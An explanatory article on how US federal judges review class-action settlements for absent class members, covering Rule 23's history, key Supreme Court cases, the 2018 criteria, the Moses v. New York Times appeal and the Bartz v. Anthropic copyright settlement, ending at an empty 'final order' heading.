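# How judges review class-action settlements on behalf of absent class members

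## Class actions and why a judge must approve the settlement

A class action is a lawsuit in which one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group with similar claims against the same defendant. Most members of the group take no part in the case, but the result still binds them. Many class actions end in a settlement instead of a trial, and in the US federal courts a class settlement takes effect only if a judge approves it. Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires this approval, which the judge may give only after finding the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

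Ordinary lawsuits mostly do without this step. If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill and the customer offers half, the builder decides whether to take it. The builder's lawyer can advise but cannot accept without permission, and the judge has no say in the price. The builder may strike a bad bargain, but the claim and the signature are the builder's own. (Courts do look over settlements made for children, who cannot sign for themselves, and that is perhaps the nearest relative of what happens in a class action.)

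Suppose a bank wrongly takes a $40 fee from each of a million customers. The bank gains $40 million, and no customer will hire a lawyer to recover $40, because the lawyer's first hour costs more than that. One customer sues on behalf of everyone, and the bank offers $12 million to end the case. There is no practical way to ask all the customers whether they accept, because writing to them is expensive and most will not answer a letter about $40. If the settlement needed every customer's consent, a single unanswered letter would block it. If it bound only those who agreed, the bank would still face claims from the rest, and it is paying to end all the claims.

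### Who takes part, and in what order

The customer who sues is the class representative. Class counsel are the lawyers the court appoints to act for the whole group. The other 999,999 customers are absent class members. The case will decide their claims, but they are not named parties and do not take part.

A representative who files a class action has no power to bind the other class members until the court certifies the class, which means deciding that the case may proceed, or settle, as a class action. When a plaintiff named Knowles promised to limit the damages his proposed class would seek, the Supreme Court held that he "cannot legally bind members of the proposed class before the class is certified", in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Jurisdiction and the Class Action Fairness Act*. To certify a class, a judge must find that it is too numerous to bring everyone into court,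 that its members share questions of law or fact, that the representative's claims are typical and that the representative will protect the others adequately. In a suit for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives.

Often the two sides settle before a class is certified, then ask the judge to certify it and approve the settlement together. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices Implementing 2018 Amendments to Rule 23*, from Duke Law School, describes two stages. At preliminary approval, the judge asks whether final approval is likely, which is a more lenient standard than the one for final approval itself, and if so allows notice to go out to class members. Class members then have time to respond, the judge holds a hearing, and final approval makes the settlement binding.

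The notice must be the best practicable, with individual notice to everyone the parties can identify through reasonable effort. Since 2018 the rule has expressly allowed email and other electronic means as well as post, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *As of December 1, New Rules Alter Class Action Notices*. A bank customer can opt out, but then gets no money from the settlement and is left with a $40 claim that no lawyer will take. A customer who objects stays in the class and asks the judge to reject or change the settlement or the fee. A customer who ignores the notice also stays in the class, but some settlements pay only those who submit a claim form.

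Class members who do not opt out of a settlement release their claims against the defendant and cannot bring them again, even in a suit of their own, according to the law-firm guide in Lexology's *Class Actions*. A release can also cover claims that the lawsuit never raised. The Bolch Judicial Institute suggests that the parties "may" tell the judge about any difference between the released claims and those in the lawsuit.

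### What a settlement pays, and what the lawyers get

In the simplest form, the common fund, the bank pays $12 million and owes nothing more. If $3 million goes to the lawyers and $1 million to notice and administration, $8 million remains. The bank has its customers' account details, so it could credit all million of them with $8 each. The settlement could instead require customers to file claims. If 100,000 do and each gets the full $40, they receive $4 million in total, and someone has to decide what happens to the other $4 million. It can go to the same claimants in a second round, to a charity (called cy pres), or back to the bank (called a reversion).

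A claims-made settlement has no fixed total. The bank promises $40 to every customer who files a valid claim, and both sides can describe the deal as worth up to $40 million. If 50,000 people file valid claims, the bank pays them $2 million in total. Coupon settlements replace money with a discount, such as $10 off next year's account fee, which is worth nothing to a customer who has left the bank. The Bolch Judicial Institute lists coupon deals among those in which the class gets little or nothing, and recommends that judges ask for more information about them. It says the same of deals in which much of the money goes to lawyers or third parties, or may return to the defendant.

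The headline figure can also understate a settlement's value. In litigation over insurance that mortgage lenders had bought at borrowers' expense, settlements offered 8 to 12.5 percent of what the lenders had charged. But most of the charge was for real insurance, and only the excess was in dispute. Class counsel argued, and the courts accepted, that borrowers were recovering almost all of the overcharge. These were claims-made settlements, so only borrowers who filed a claim received that recovery.

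Judges set class counsel's fee in one of two ways.

- **Percentage of the fund:** 25% × $12 million = $3 million.
- **Lodestar and multiplier:** 3,000 reasonable hours × $500 an hour = $1.5 million, and a multiplier of 2 makes it $3 million.

The multiplier mainly compensates class counsel for risk, since they usually earn nothing if they lose. I chose these figures so that the two methods agree, but in real cases the results can be far apart, and a judge may use one method to check the other. The fee under the percentage method also depends on which amount the percentage is applied to. In the claims-made version of the bank case, 25 percent of the $40 million offered is $10 million, five times what the customers received, while 25 percent of the money paid out is $500,000. Lawyers therefore have their own reasons to prefer one form of deal to another, and these may not match the class's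 interests.

### Binding people who never agreed

In American law, a court judgment generally binds only the parties to the case. Class suits are an exception, and the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit on that exception in *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). Some five hundred landowners in part of Chicago had reportedly signed an agreement not to sell or lease to Black people, which took effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed. In an earlier lawsuit, a landowner seeking to enforce the agreement and the four people she was suing had told the court, as an agreed fact, that the owners of 95 percent had signed. The true figure was about 54 percent. When the Hansberrys, who were Black, acquired land in the area and owners sued to enforce the agreement, the Illinois courts would not let them use the true figure in their defense, reasoning that the earlier case had been a class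 suit and that the Hansberrys belonged to the class.

The Supreme Court reversed because of a conflict of interest, not because the 95 percent was false. The earlier plaintiff wanted the agreement enforced and the Hansberrys needed it to fail, so she could not represent them. The four defendants could not represent them either, because nobody had treated those defendants as representing anyone else. Absent people can be bound where the procedure "fairly insures the protection of the interests of absent parties", and being called members of the same class is not enough. Justice Stone also warned that loose representation would create opportunities for the "fraudulent and collusive sacrifice" of absent people's rights. His warning bears directly on settlements, because an agreed fact is itself a small settlement in which two sides stop arguing about something and a third person has to live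 with the result.

Ten years later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on notice in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950), which was not a class action. A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts, nearly $3 million in all, into one fund, and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end every beneficiary's right to sue the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period the accounts covered. The only notice of the proceeding was a newspaper advertisement that ran for four weeks and did not name the beneficiaries. Justice Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". Notice must be reasonably calculated to reach the people affected, and the bank, which regularly sent many of them their income, had to write to those whose addresses it knew. The advertisement was enough for people it could not trace.

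The Court did not require every letter to arrive. Everyone in the fund had the same interest in honest management, so if notice reached most of those who might object, a successful objection by any of them would help everyone. This argument is sensible and fairly easy to apply to class settlements, but it assumes that somebody who gets the letter will bother to object. A trust beneficiary might, but it is less clear that a person owed $40 would. The New York court had also appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Mullane, as special guardian for those with an interest in the fund's income, and he challenged the notice up to the Supreme Court. Rule 23 does not require a guardian for absent class members.

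The case closest to the bank example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Phillips Petroleum Company v. Shutts* (1985). Phillips had held back $11.3 million in gas royalties while regulators considered its price increases, then paid the royalties without interest. Three royalty owners sued in Kansas on behalf of 33,000, whose claims averaged $100. Each owner was sent a first-class letter with a form to return if they wanted to leave the class. About 3,400 returned it, and another 1,500 were excluded because their letters could not be delivered, leaving 28,100 in the class. Some 97 percent of the class had no apparent connection with Kansas apart from the lawsuit.

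In *Shutts*, the defendant, Phillips, argued that the Kansas court had no power over absent class members. Defendants have their own interest in sound procedure, because they want to know that a class they have defeated or paid cannot sue again. The Court held that the procedure was sound. Due process required notice, a chance to appear, a chance to opt out and adequate representation, but it did not require members to sign up. Phillips did win on a separate point, that Kansas could not apply its own law to every claim. In *Irvin v. Harris* (2019), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes *Shutts* that an absent class member "is not required to do anything". It concludes that class members need not step in to keep their right to adequate representatives, and that good lawyers do not make up for inadequate representatives.

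Lawyers disagree about how much the opt-out right matters. *Due Process, Class Action Opt Outs, and the Right Not to Sue*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that the Court justifies the right by each person's interest in having their own day in court, which makes virtually no sense when the claims are too small to sue on. Monaghan, a law professor, criticizes a related reading of *Shutts*, under which failing to opt out counts as consent and is enough to make the judgment binding. He argues that members must be adequately represented throughout, whether or not they return the opt-out form. I find this persuasive for small claims, because when someone owed $40 doesn't respond, a court learns almost nothing about whether they like the settlement.

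### The rules of 1938 and 1966

The federal rule in force from 1842 to 1912 allowed group suits but left the rights of absent parties untouched, according to *Brief History of Rule 23*. The first Rule 23, in 1938, introduced the requirement of court approval. Harkins's *Federal Rule 23* reprints the text, under which a class action "shall not be dismissed or compromised without the approval of the court". The rule gave no test for approval, and it required notice of a settlement for only one of its three kinds of class, the "true" class, whose members held a right jointly. Judges decided whether to require notice for the "hybrid" class, whose members had separate claims to the same property, and the "spurious" class, whose members shared only a legal or factual question.

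The bank's customers would have been a spurious class, and the prevailing view was that a judgment in such a case bound only people who had actually joined it, so a customer who did nothing would have lost no rights. The approval clause still had some force. In *Robbins v. Sperry Corp* (S.D.N.Y. 1940), a federal trial judge in New York relied partly on it in refusing to let plaintiffs drop one defendant. But the decision was only a few sentences long and did not explain what would make a settlement good enough.

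The 1966 revision made silence count as staying in the class. It replaced the three categories and created, in Rule 23(b)(3), the modern class action for money, in which the judgment covers everyone who received notice and did not ask to leave. Members who could be identified with reasonable effort got individual notice, and all members got an unqualified right to opt out, which an earlier draft had qualified. Notice of a settlement became compulsory in every class action. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (1965), which drafted the revision, argued that without it the courts might be out of reach for people whose stakes were low, or who "by reason of poverty or ignorance will not go it alone".

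One committee member, John P. Frank, dissented. The committee answered several objections, including that the new rule invaded the liberties of class members. It replied that a person who ignored the notice would do better than before, because "he will get fair representation in the action". If the notice or the representation fell short of due process, the judgment would not bind that person, but this could be tested only in a later lawsuit. It is unclear how far the drafters foresaw the rule's effects. *The History of the Modern Class Action, Part I* (Marcus, 2013) quotes a 1997 exchange in which Arthur Miller was asked whether he would have torn up (b)(3) had he known in 1963 what was coming. "In '63 I might have said that", Miller replied, adding that he had been "a young punk kid".

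The committee's answer works best when somebody fights the case to the end. The 1966 change gave a customer who stayed silent a representative and a share in whatever the case won, instead of a claim that was worthless in practice. In a settlement, though, class counsel and a representative with only $40 at stake agree to give up the claims of a million people for a price. Most of those people have said nothing, and many may never have seen the notice. The judge's approval takes the place of their consent, but until 2018 the rule itself did not list what a judge must consider before giving it.

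## The test judges apply

Rule 23 contained no standard for approving a class settlement until a 2003 amendment added the words "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Trial judges had been using lists of factors drawn up by the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region called a circuit. According to Veldman's *A Rule Change Is, After All, a Rule Change* (2024), the committee that drafts the federal rules tried to combine those lists into four criteria, which took effect in December 2018. Judges must now consider all four, but the rule doesn't assign them weights or set a threshold for approval.

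### From the motion to the appeal

One lawsuit that went through every step began in June 2020, when Maribel Moses sued the New York Times on behalf of California subscribers. She alleged that the company had renewed their subscriptions automatically without the disclosures that state law requires. The two sides exchanged some information informally, spent nine hours with a mediator and signed a settlement in March 2021, according to the Second Circuit's *Maribel Moses v. The New York Times Company* (2023). The settlement covered 876,606 people. The company would pay $1.65 million into a fund, from which class counsel could take up to $1.25 million. Class members who filed a form would share the remaining cash, and the others would get a code for a free month of a Times product.

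The parties first ask the judge to send notice to the class, and they must give the judge enough information to decide whether to do so. According to the drafting committee's official note, printed with the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019), this information should ordinarily cover what class members would get, how they would claim it, how many probably would, where unclaimed money would go, and what might happen if the case went on. The parties should also tell the judge how much evidence the lawyers have gathered, what fee the lawyers will request, and which other lawsuits the release would affect. They must also identify any side agreements.

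A judge who finds that final approval is likely orders notice sent to the class. The committee wanted a "solid record" by this point, with the parties having filed nearly everything they will later rely on. This makes sense, because a judge who has already notified 876,606 people of a settlement may be reluctant to tell them it has been rejected. Rule 23(f), which lets parties ask for an early appeal on certification, does not apply to this first ruling.

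In the *Times* case, about 95 percent of class members received direct notice. In all, 10,541 members claimed cash, 18 opted out and three objected. Two objectors wrote short letters calling the lawsuit frivolous. The third, Eric Alan Isaacson, a lawyer and subscriber, argued in detail that the deal was unfair and the fee too high.

An objector must give specific grounds and state whether the objection applies only to them, to part of the class or to all of it. The committee warned judges not to make this requirement too hard to meet for people without lawyers. Since 2018 nobody may pay an objector to drop an objection or an appeal unless the judge approves the payment after a hearing, because some objectors had used the threat of delay to extract money for themselves. If the court certified the class before the settlement existed, members may have passed up their chance to opt out without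 knowing its terms, so the judge can refuse to approve the settlement unless they get another chance.

Judge Ronnie Abrams heard Isaacson's arguments on September 10, 2021. Three days later she certified the class and approved the *Times* settlement together.

A judge can approve or reject a settlement and can tell the parties what would have to change, but cannot make those changes. The settlement is a contract, and a judge who increased the payment would be holding the defendant to terms it never agreed to. The judge does, however, set class counsel's fee and can cut it. A cut helps class members only if the agreement keeps the unawarded money in the settlement fund rather than returning it to the defendant.

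Isaacson appealed. Appeals courts review a settlement approval for "abuse of discretion", which means they overturn it only if the trial judge got the law wrong, made a clear factual mistake or reached a result outside the range of permissible decisions. They decide only legal questions without deferring to the trial judge. An appeals court can therefore uphold a settlement that its own judges would have rejected.

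In August 2023 the Second Circuit found legal errors and set the approval aside without writing new terms. The parties returned to mediation and signed a new agreement in April 2024. Judge Abrams approved it that October, and the Second Circuit upheld it in *Moses v. The New York Times Company* in February 2026, more than five and a half years after Moses sued.

### The older lists

The best known of the appeals courts' lists comes from *City of Detroit v. Grinnell Corp.*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1974. Its nine factors are:

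1. how complicated, costly and slow the rest of the case would be;
2. how class members have responded to the deal;
3. how far the case has got and how much discovery there has been, meaning the evidence that each side has had to hand over;
4. the risk of failing to prove that the defendant is liable;
5. the risk of failing to prove how much it owes;
6. the risk that the class would not stay certified to the end of a trial;
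7. whether the defendant could afford to pay more;
8. how the fund compares with the best result the class could hope for;
9. how it compares with a possible result once the judge has allowed for every risk of going on.

The Third Circuit adopted essentially the same nine factors in *Girsh v. Jepson* (1975) and later added six optional ones from a case about the insurer Prudential. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, used eight, usually named after *Hanlon v. Chrysler* (1998) or *Churchill Village v. General Electric* (2004). When the rules committee held a conference on the subject in Dallas in 2015, the discussion started from the premise that there were "11 dialects" of settlement review.

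| What the judge weighs | *Grinnell*, *Girsh* | *Hanlon*, *Churchill* | Rule 23(e)(2) since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the case, and the cost and delay of going on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount offered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of losing certification | Yes | Yes | In the note only |
| Stage of the case and evidence gathered | Yes | Yes | In the note only |
| Class members' reaction | Yes | Yes | In the note only |
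| Defendant's ability to pay more | Yes | No | No |
| Class counsel's experience and views | No | Yes | No |
| Presence of a government participant | No | Yes | No |
| How well counsel and representatives served the class | No | No | Yes |
| Arm's-length bargaining | No | No | Yes |
| How the money reaches class members | No | No | Yes |
| Lawyers' fees | No | No | Yes |
| Side agreements | No | No | Yes |
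| Fair treatment of class members relative to each other | No | No | Yes |

The change was a little less sharp than the table suggests, because courts also examined fees and bargaining outside their lists, and the Fifth Circuit's list began with fraud and collusion. But the older factors mostly concern whether the total is a good price for the case. A judge could apply all nine *Grinnell* factors without asking how much of the total would reach class members.

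Some of the older factors are also weak evidence. The committee thought that support from the lawyers who had negotiated a deal was little indication of its merits. "The reaction of the class" has a similar problem. In the *Times* case, Judge Abrams cited that reaction in support of the settlement, and only 18 of 876,606 people had opted out. But each person had only a few dollars at stake, so the number would probably be tiny for a poor settlement as well.

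### The four criteria and the evidence for them

Rule 23(e)(2) directs the judge to consider whether:

- (A) class counsel and the class representatives have done an adequate job for the class;
- (B) the two sides bargained at arm's length, as real opponents;
- (C) class members get adequate relief, given (i) what a trial and appeal would cost, how long they would take and how they might end, (ii) how well the money will reach people, (iii) how much the lawyers are to get and when, and (iv) any side agreements;
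- (D) the deal is equitable as between one class member and another.

For (A), the judge looks at what the lawyers did in this case more than at their reputation. The evidence includes the documents they obtained, the results of similar cases and any rival lawsuits on behalf of the same people. In the bank example, a judge would want to know whether class counsel had seen the bank's own count of the wrongful fees, because without it they could hardly know whether $12 million was a good offer.

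Judges look to the negotiations for evidence of (B), that the parties bargained at arm's length. A neutral mediator's involvement supports that finding but does not prove that anyone pushed hard for the class. The committee suggested paying particular attention to how the parties negotiated class counsel's fee.

Under (C), the judge compares the offer with the value of continuing the lawsuit. This comparison is the hardest part and has its own subsection below. The judge also examines how class members will be paid. The claims process should stop unjustified claims without being "unduly demanding", so a bank that could credit its customers' accounts directly ought to explain why they must fill in a form. The judge can ask for a report on how many people claimed, and can hold back part of class counsel's fee until the report arrives.

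In the second *Times* settlement, Judge Abrams first considered evidence on the fee, including the 1,069 hours of work, the novelty of the legal theory and the lawyers' experience, and then compared the one-third share with fees in other cases. Side agreements matter because they may change what the main document appears to promise. A common one lets the defendant withdraw if too many people opt out.

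Equitable treatment under (D) can mean different payments, since some class members may have stronger claims or lose more through the release. The criterion also covers the payments that class representatives often receive for their work. Moses got $5,000 from a fund worth $2.71 per class member. The Second Circuit accepted this because she had helped with the investigation, the complaint and the documents, and because such awards usually fall between $1,000 and $20,000.

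The Eleventh Circuit, in the southeast, holds that Supreme Court precedent forbids incentive awards to class representatives altogether. Isaacson's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement among the circuits, arguing that the promise of an award can induce representatives to accept settlements that recover little for everyone else. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules also had these awards on its October 2025 agenda, along with the approval of settlements before certification.

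A judge can approve a settlement that fails one criterion. In 2010 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, proposed a stricter test, under which the judge would make a finding on each criterion and reject the settlement if any finding was negative. The committee later chose softer wording, under which a judge approves a settlement on finding it fair "after considering whether" the criteria are met.

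### Putting a price on the claims

To judge whether an offer is adequate, a judge needs some idea of what the claims are worth if the case goes on. Suppose the class would recover $100 million if it won, the money would arrive in three years, and getting there would cost $5 million. Money in three years is worth less than money now, so the calculation discounts it by 5 percent a year. If the chance of winning is 40 percent:

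- 0.40 × $100 million = $40 million
- $40 million ÷ 1.05³ = $34.6 million in today's money
- $34.6 million − $5 million = $29.6 million

If the chance of winning is 25 percent, the same steps give $25 million, then $21.6 million, then $16.6 million. If the defendant offers $20 million, the class would give up almost $10 million by settling when its chance is 40 percent, but would gain more than $3 million when its chance is 25 percent. The offer is too low if the chance of winning is above about 29 percent.

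The result here depends mainly on the probability of winning. If the case took six years instead of three, a 40 percent chance would still be worth about $24.8 million, and the offer would still be too low. Nobody can check the probability, even after a trial, because a win would be unsurprising at either 25 or 40 percent.

Breaking the probability into parts helps less than one might hope. Three of the *Grinnell* factors are the risks on liability, on damages and on keeping the class together. Suppose a judge puts the chances of getting past them at 70, 80 and 70 percent. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 39 percent. A slightly more pessimistic judge says 60, 70 and 60 percent, for a combined chance of 25 percent. The judges differ by only ten points on each risk, well within what sensible lawyers disagree about, yet they would reach opposite conclusions about the $20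 million.

In its note, the committee concedes that the forecast "cannot be done with arithmetic accuracy" but describes it as a benchmark. The calculation can help a judge catch a terrible offer. An offer of $3 million in the same case, for example, would be adequate only if the chance of winning were below about 9 percent, and a judge who had already seen decent evidence of wrongdoing could conclude with some confidence that the chance was higher. The calculation is much less useful for telling a mediocre offer from a good one.

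Isaacson complained that class counsel in the second *Times* settlement, for $2.375 million, had never stated the best possible recovery. Judge Abrams had instead accepted a benchmark from the plaintiff's side, the number of class members times $4, roughly the price of a month's subscription. By that measure, the fund was 74 percent of the best possible recovery, a higher share than in other settlements that judges in the circuit had approved. The Second Circuit held that this was within her discretion.

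The 74 percent figure is rough. At $4 each, the 876,606 members in Isaacson's petition would receive $3.5 million. The fund is 68 percent of that, so the court's figure implies a class of about 800,000. Counting only one month per member matters far more. Moses's theory was that subscribers who got no proper notice should have received "at least" a month free, and some people in a class covering almost five years had presumably renewed many times. If the best-case recovery were six months each, the fund would be 11 percent of it.

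The settlement may still have been acceptable. Moses conceded that the theory was relatively novel, and 11 percent of an optimistic figure can be a reasonable price for a doubtful claim. But the side asking for approval supplied the benchmark, and the appeals court did not require a better one.

### The end of the presumption of fairness

Judges struggle to check whether a settlement amount is fair, so it makes sense to look at how the parties reached it. Before 2018, several appeals courts let judges presume a settlement was fair if experienced lawyers had negotiated it at arm's length after enough discovery. A good argument for this presumption is that when two well-informed opponents bargain hard over a claim, the amount they agree on is probably better evidence of its value than a judge's guess.

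The argument's weakness is that it applies only to the total, not to how the lawyers and the class divide it. A defendant has good reason to fight over how much it pays but little reason to care who gets it. The first *Times* settlement, which involved nine hours of mediation, could be a genuine compromise on the amount and still leave class counsel with 76 percent of the cash.

Judge Abrams had applied the presumption. In the 2023 decision, the Second Circuit held that the 2018 rule prohibits it, because arm's-length bargaining is now one of four criteria and meeting one does not create a presumption that the others are met. Such bargaining still counts in favor of a settlement, and its absence would count heavily against one. The court kept the *Grinnell* factors as a "useful framework", but the rule's text prevails where they conflict.

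The court found that Judge Abrams had made a second error by considering the fee separately from the fairness of the settlement, when the rule requires judges to consider them together. The error mattered a great deal in this case because she had counted the free-month codes at their face value of $3.9 million. That made the whole deal worth about $5.6 million and the $1.25 million fee only 22.5 percent of it. The codes could not extend an existing subscription, so a subscriber angry about being renewed had to start another subscription to get anything. The Second Circuit classed the codes as coupons. Under a 2005 federal statute, the part of a fee based on coupons must reflect the value of those that class members actually redeem.

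The new settlement dropped the codes, raised the cash fund from $1.65 million to $2.375 million and cut the lawyers' share to a third. After the fee and Moses's $5,000, but before any notice and administration costs, the cash for class members rose from about $395,000 to about $1.58 million. The review worked in cash terms, but it took three more years, and after the fee the new fund came to only $1.81 per class member. The improvement depended on one subscriber who happened to be a lawyer and was willing to appeal. None of the other 876,605 class members raised a detailed objection.

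### How much the 2018 criteria changed

Veldman mainly discusses a disagreement between two appeals courts. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighboring states, has its own older list of four fairness factors and five adequacy factors. In 2020 it said that the new criteria "almost completely overlap" with these, and some trial judges there have kept using the old factors. The Ninth Circuit treats the same rule as a real change. In *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021), it reversed a judge who had relied on the old list, and it required judges to scrutinize fee terms closely even in settlements reached after certification. It has also said that, under the rule, a settlement is assumed invalid until the judge finds otherwise.

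The Fourth and Ninth Circuits can each find support in the committee's note. The committee wrote that it did not want "to displace any factor", which favors the Fourth Circuit, but it also complained that long lists distract judges from the central concerns, which favors the Ninth. Veldman blames the drafting process, in which the committee put consensus first and people who disagreed about the purpose of class actions settled on words that each side could accept.

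Some see compensation as the purpose of class actions, so they consider a settlement that pays lawyers and few class members a failure. Others think class actions should also deter wrongdoing, and on that view a bank's $12 million payment helps do that even if many customers never collect. Several plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups told the committee that too much attention to payout rates could make small consumer cases not worth bringing. The committee left the text unchanged because it thought the text fairly clearly did not set an absolute standard.

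Veldman thinks the Ninth Circuit has the better reading, and his argument from the text is strong. The rule includes fees and claims procedures, which most of the old lists don't clearly cover, so a judge who uses only an old list may never consider them. His more general argument, that a rule change ought to change something, is weaker, because rulemakers sometimes write down what courts already do. Veldman himself says the 2003 amendment partly did this.

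It is also unclear how much the split matters to class members. Veldman compares the courts' reasoning, not their approval rates, and he found that some Ninth Circuit trial judges still apply the *Hanlon* factors and then add a separate check for collusion.

Appeals courts have since mostly moved toward the Ninth Circuit's approach. In *Kurtz v. Kimberly-Clark* (2025), the Second Circuit required judges to compare the lawyers' share of the recovery with the class's. In *Drazen v. Pinto* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an approval partly because the trial judge had not considered the 2018 criteria. *Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)* (Lewis, Johnstone and colleagues, July 2026) reviews these decisions and concludes that the amendments have largely produced the consistency the committee wanted, and that appeals courts have become more willing to reverse.

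Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm that often defends companies, wrote the review, and they would know if approvals had become riskier for their clients. But the decisions they discuss come from the Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, so their review does not show that the Fourth Circuit has changed its approach. They also picked out reversals and did not count how many approvals the appeals courts upheld over the same years.

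### Why fair terms are not enough

Judges must also certify the class, and two Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s do not let them skip this step just because they like the settlement's terms. Both concerned asbestos, which can cause disease decades after exposure. In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), twenty former asbestos manufacturers and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers filed a complaint, an answer, a finished settlement and a request for certification together. They never intended to litigate. The class was everyone who had not yet sued and who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos or had an exposed family member. That was hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. The settlement set payment ranges for different diseases, and the trial judge found it fair.

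The Supreme Court held that finding a settlement fair could not justify certifying the class. Judicial approval under Rule 23(e) is an additional protection for a class that already qualifies for certification. The judge can take the settlement into account when deciding whether to certify, and need not consider whether a trial would be manageable, because there will be no trial. But the judge must give "undiluted, even heightened" attention to the requirements that protect absent class members, since there will be no later chance to adjust the class as the case develops.

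The Court gave two practical reasons. Without firm requirements, certification would depend on a judge's overall impression of the deal. And if a class could settle when it could never go to trial, its lawyers could not use the threat of trial to bargain, and the judge would see a deal that nobody had tested in an adversarial process. The second reason is connected to the valuation problem, because the defendant knows that lawyers who cannot take a case to trial have almost no chance of winning, whatever the merits of their clients' claims.

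The main defect in *Amchem* was a conflict inside the class. People who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while people who had been exposed but were still healthy needed a fund that would last and be protected against inflation. The settlement had no inflation adjustment, capped the number of claims payable each year and let only a few people a year leave it later. More than half of the nine lead plaintiffs were already ill, and all nine represented the entire class, so nobody was responsible for bargaining for the healthy group alone. The Court found "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for the different groups.

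In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a class that members could not leave. Courts allow this when a fund is too small to pay everyone, because otherwise the first people to sue would take it all. The lower courts had found no conflict serious enough to matter, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that the parties had to show that something other than their own agreement limited the fund, and that they had divided it through a process that addressed conflicts among class members. A class split between present and future victims needed subclasses with separate lawyers.

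These decisions protect absent class members without relying on a forecast of the trial. A judge cannot tell whether the chance of winning is 25 or 40 percent, but can see whether the same lawyers bargained for both the sick and the healthy. If they did, approving the terms does not fix the problem, because the healthy group might have got a better deal with its own lawyer, and there is no way to know what that deal would have been.

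An imperfect settlement could well have left many asbestos victims better off. Those who did not settle went back to the ordinary courts, where a committee of federal judges had found in 1991 that transaction costs exceeded victims' recoveries by nearly two to one and that future claimants might recover nothing. The Supreme Court accepted that a national compensation scheme might be the fairest and most efficient answer, but held that Rule 23 could not support one and that Congress would have to create it. That is a sound reading of the rule, but it did little to help victims because Congress had not yet acted.

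Separate lawyers also cost money, and almost any class can be divided into more groups. In the bank example, a settlement paid in discounts on next year's account fee would divide current customers from former ones, and a judge might reasonably want a separate lawyer for the former customers. If the bank pays cash and every customer has the same $40 claim, there are no groups to separate. The remaining conflict is between the customers and their own lawyers, and appointing more lawyers does not remove it.

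## One review from proposal to payment: Bartz v. Anthropic

Claims over books are more complicated than claims over $40 bank fees because an author and a publisher often own rights in the same title. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case against the company that makes the Claude AI models, pays per title, so an author and a publisher who share rights in a book must divide the money.

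Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but he left the piracy claims for a jury. He also certified a class for those claims. Class counsel could therefore negotiate with a trial due in December, an advantage the lawyers in *Amchem* lacked. Anthropic had some leverage too, because it had asked the Ninth Circuit for an early review of the certification. The two sides signed a term sheet on August 25 and a full agreement on September 5. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, and destroy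 the pirated files.

### The unfinished deal

Three days later Alsup refused to approve it, telling the lawyers it was "nowhere close to complete", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). The parties had no final list of books and had not settled how to notify class members or handle their claims. Class members often "get the shaft", he said, once the lawyers have agreed on the money and stopped caring. He said in court that he was denying the motion, but his written order only postponed the decision. It gave the parties until September 15 to file the lists of books and class members and until September 22 to clarify the claims procedure, according to *Judge Alsup "postpones" preliminary approval of class settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

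Alsup wanted every owner of a book to sign up on its claim form, the book to be removed if any one owner opted out, and state courts to decide ownership disputes. Class counsel had brought in lawyers for publishers and authors' groups to help design the process, and he feared that they would privately agree on a split and force it "down the throat of authors". Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey, one of the two firms appointed as class counsel, replied that the groups were there to help with complicated ownership questions. Maria Pallante, who heads the publishers' trade association, said the judge didn't understand publishing and was inviting years of litigation between authors and publishers.

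He granted preliminary approval on September 25 and explained his decision three weeks later in *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The parties now had a list of 482,460 books, and the class included only the owners of books on the list. Anthropic agreed, for the purposes of the settlement, that every listed book met the class criteria, so claimants had to prove only ownership. Under the narrow release, class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books but kept any claims about its models' outputs or about its conduct from August 25, 2025.

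Alsup gave way on other points. He accepted one owner's claim form, provided the administrator (the company that runs notice and payments) notified the other known owners and sent checks to everyone whose share the approved claim identified. Disputes would go to a special master, a neutral lawyer appointed by the court, rather than to state courts. For most books, claimants could choose an even split between author and publisher or argue for a different one. Textbooks and similar works had no preset split because their contracts showed no standard division.

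The settlement amount did not change in the seventeen days between the two hearings. The judge used that time, by withholding approval, to get real improvements in who would get the money, how they would claim it and exactly what they were giving up.

Judge Alsup kept supervising the settlement after preliminary approval. He had the parties remove wording that seemed to "guarantee" a payment, and barred any change to the list of books without the court's permission. In November, Alsup (2025) wrote in *Judge Alsup Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* that a status summary on the settlement website "misleadingly suggests the settlement will go from start to finish with no opt outs".

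### The final order

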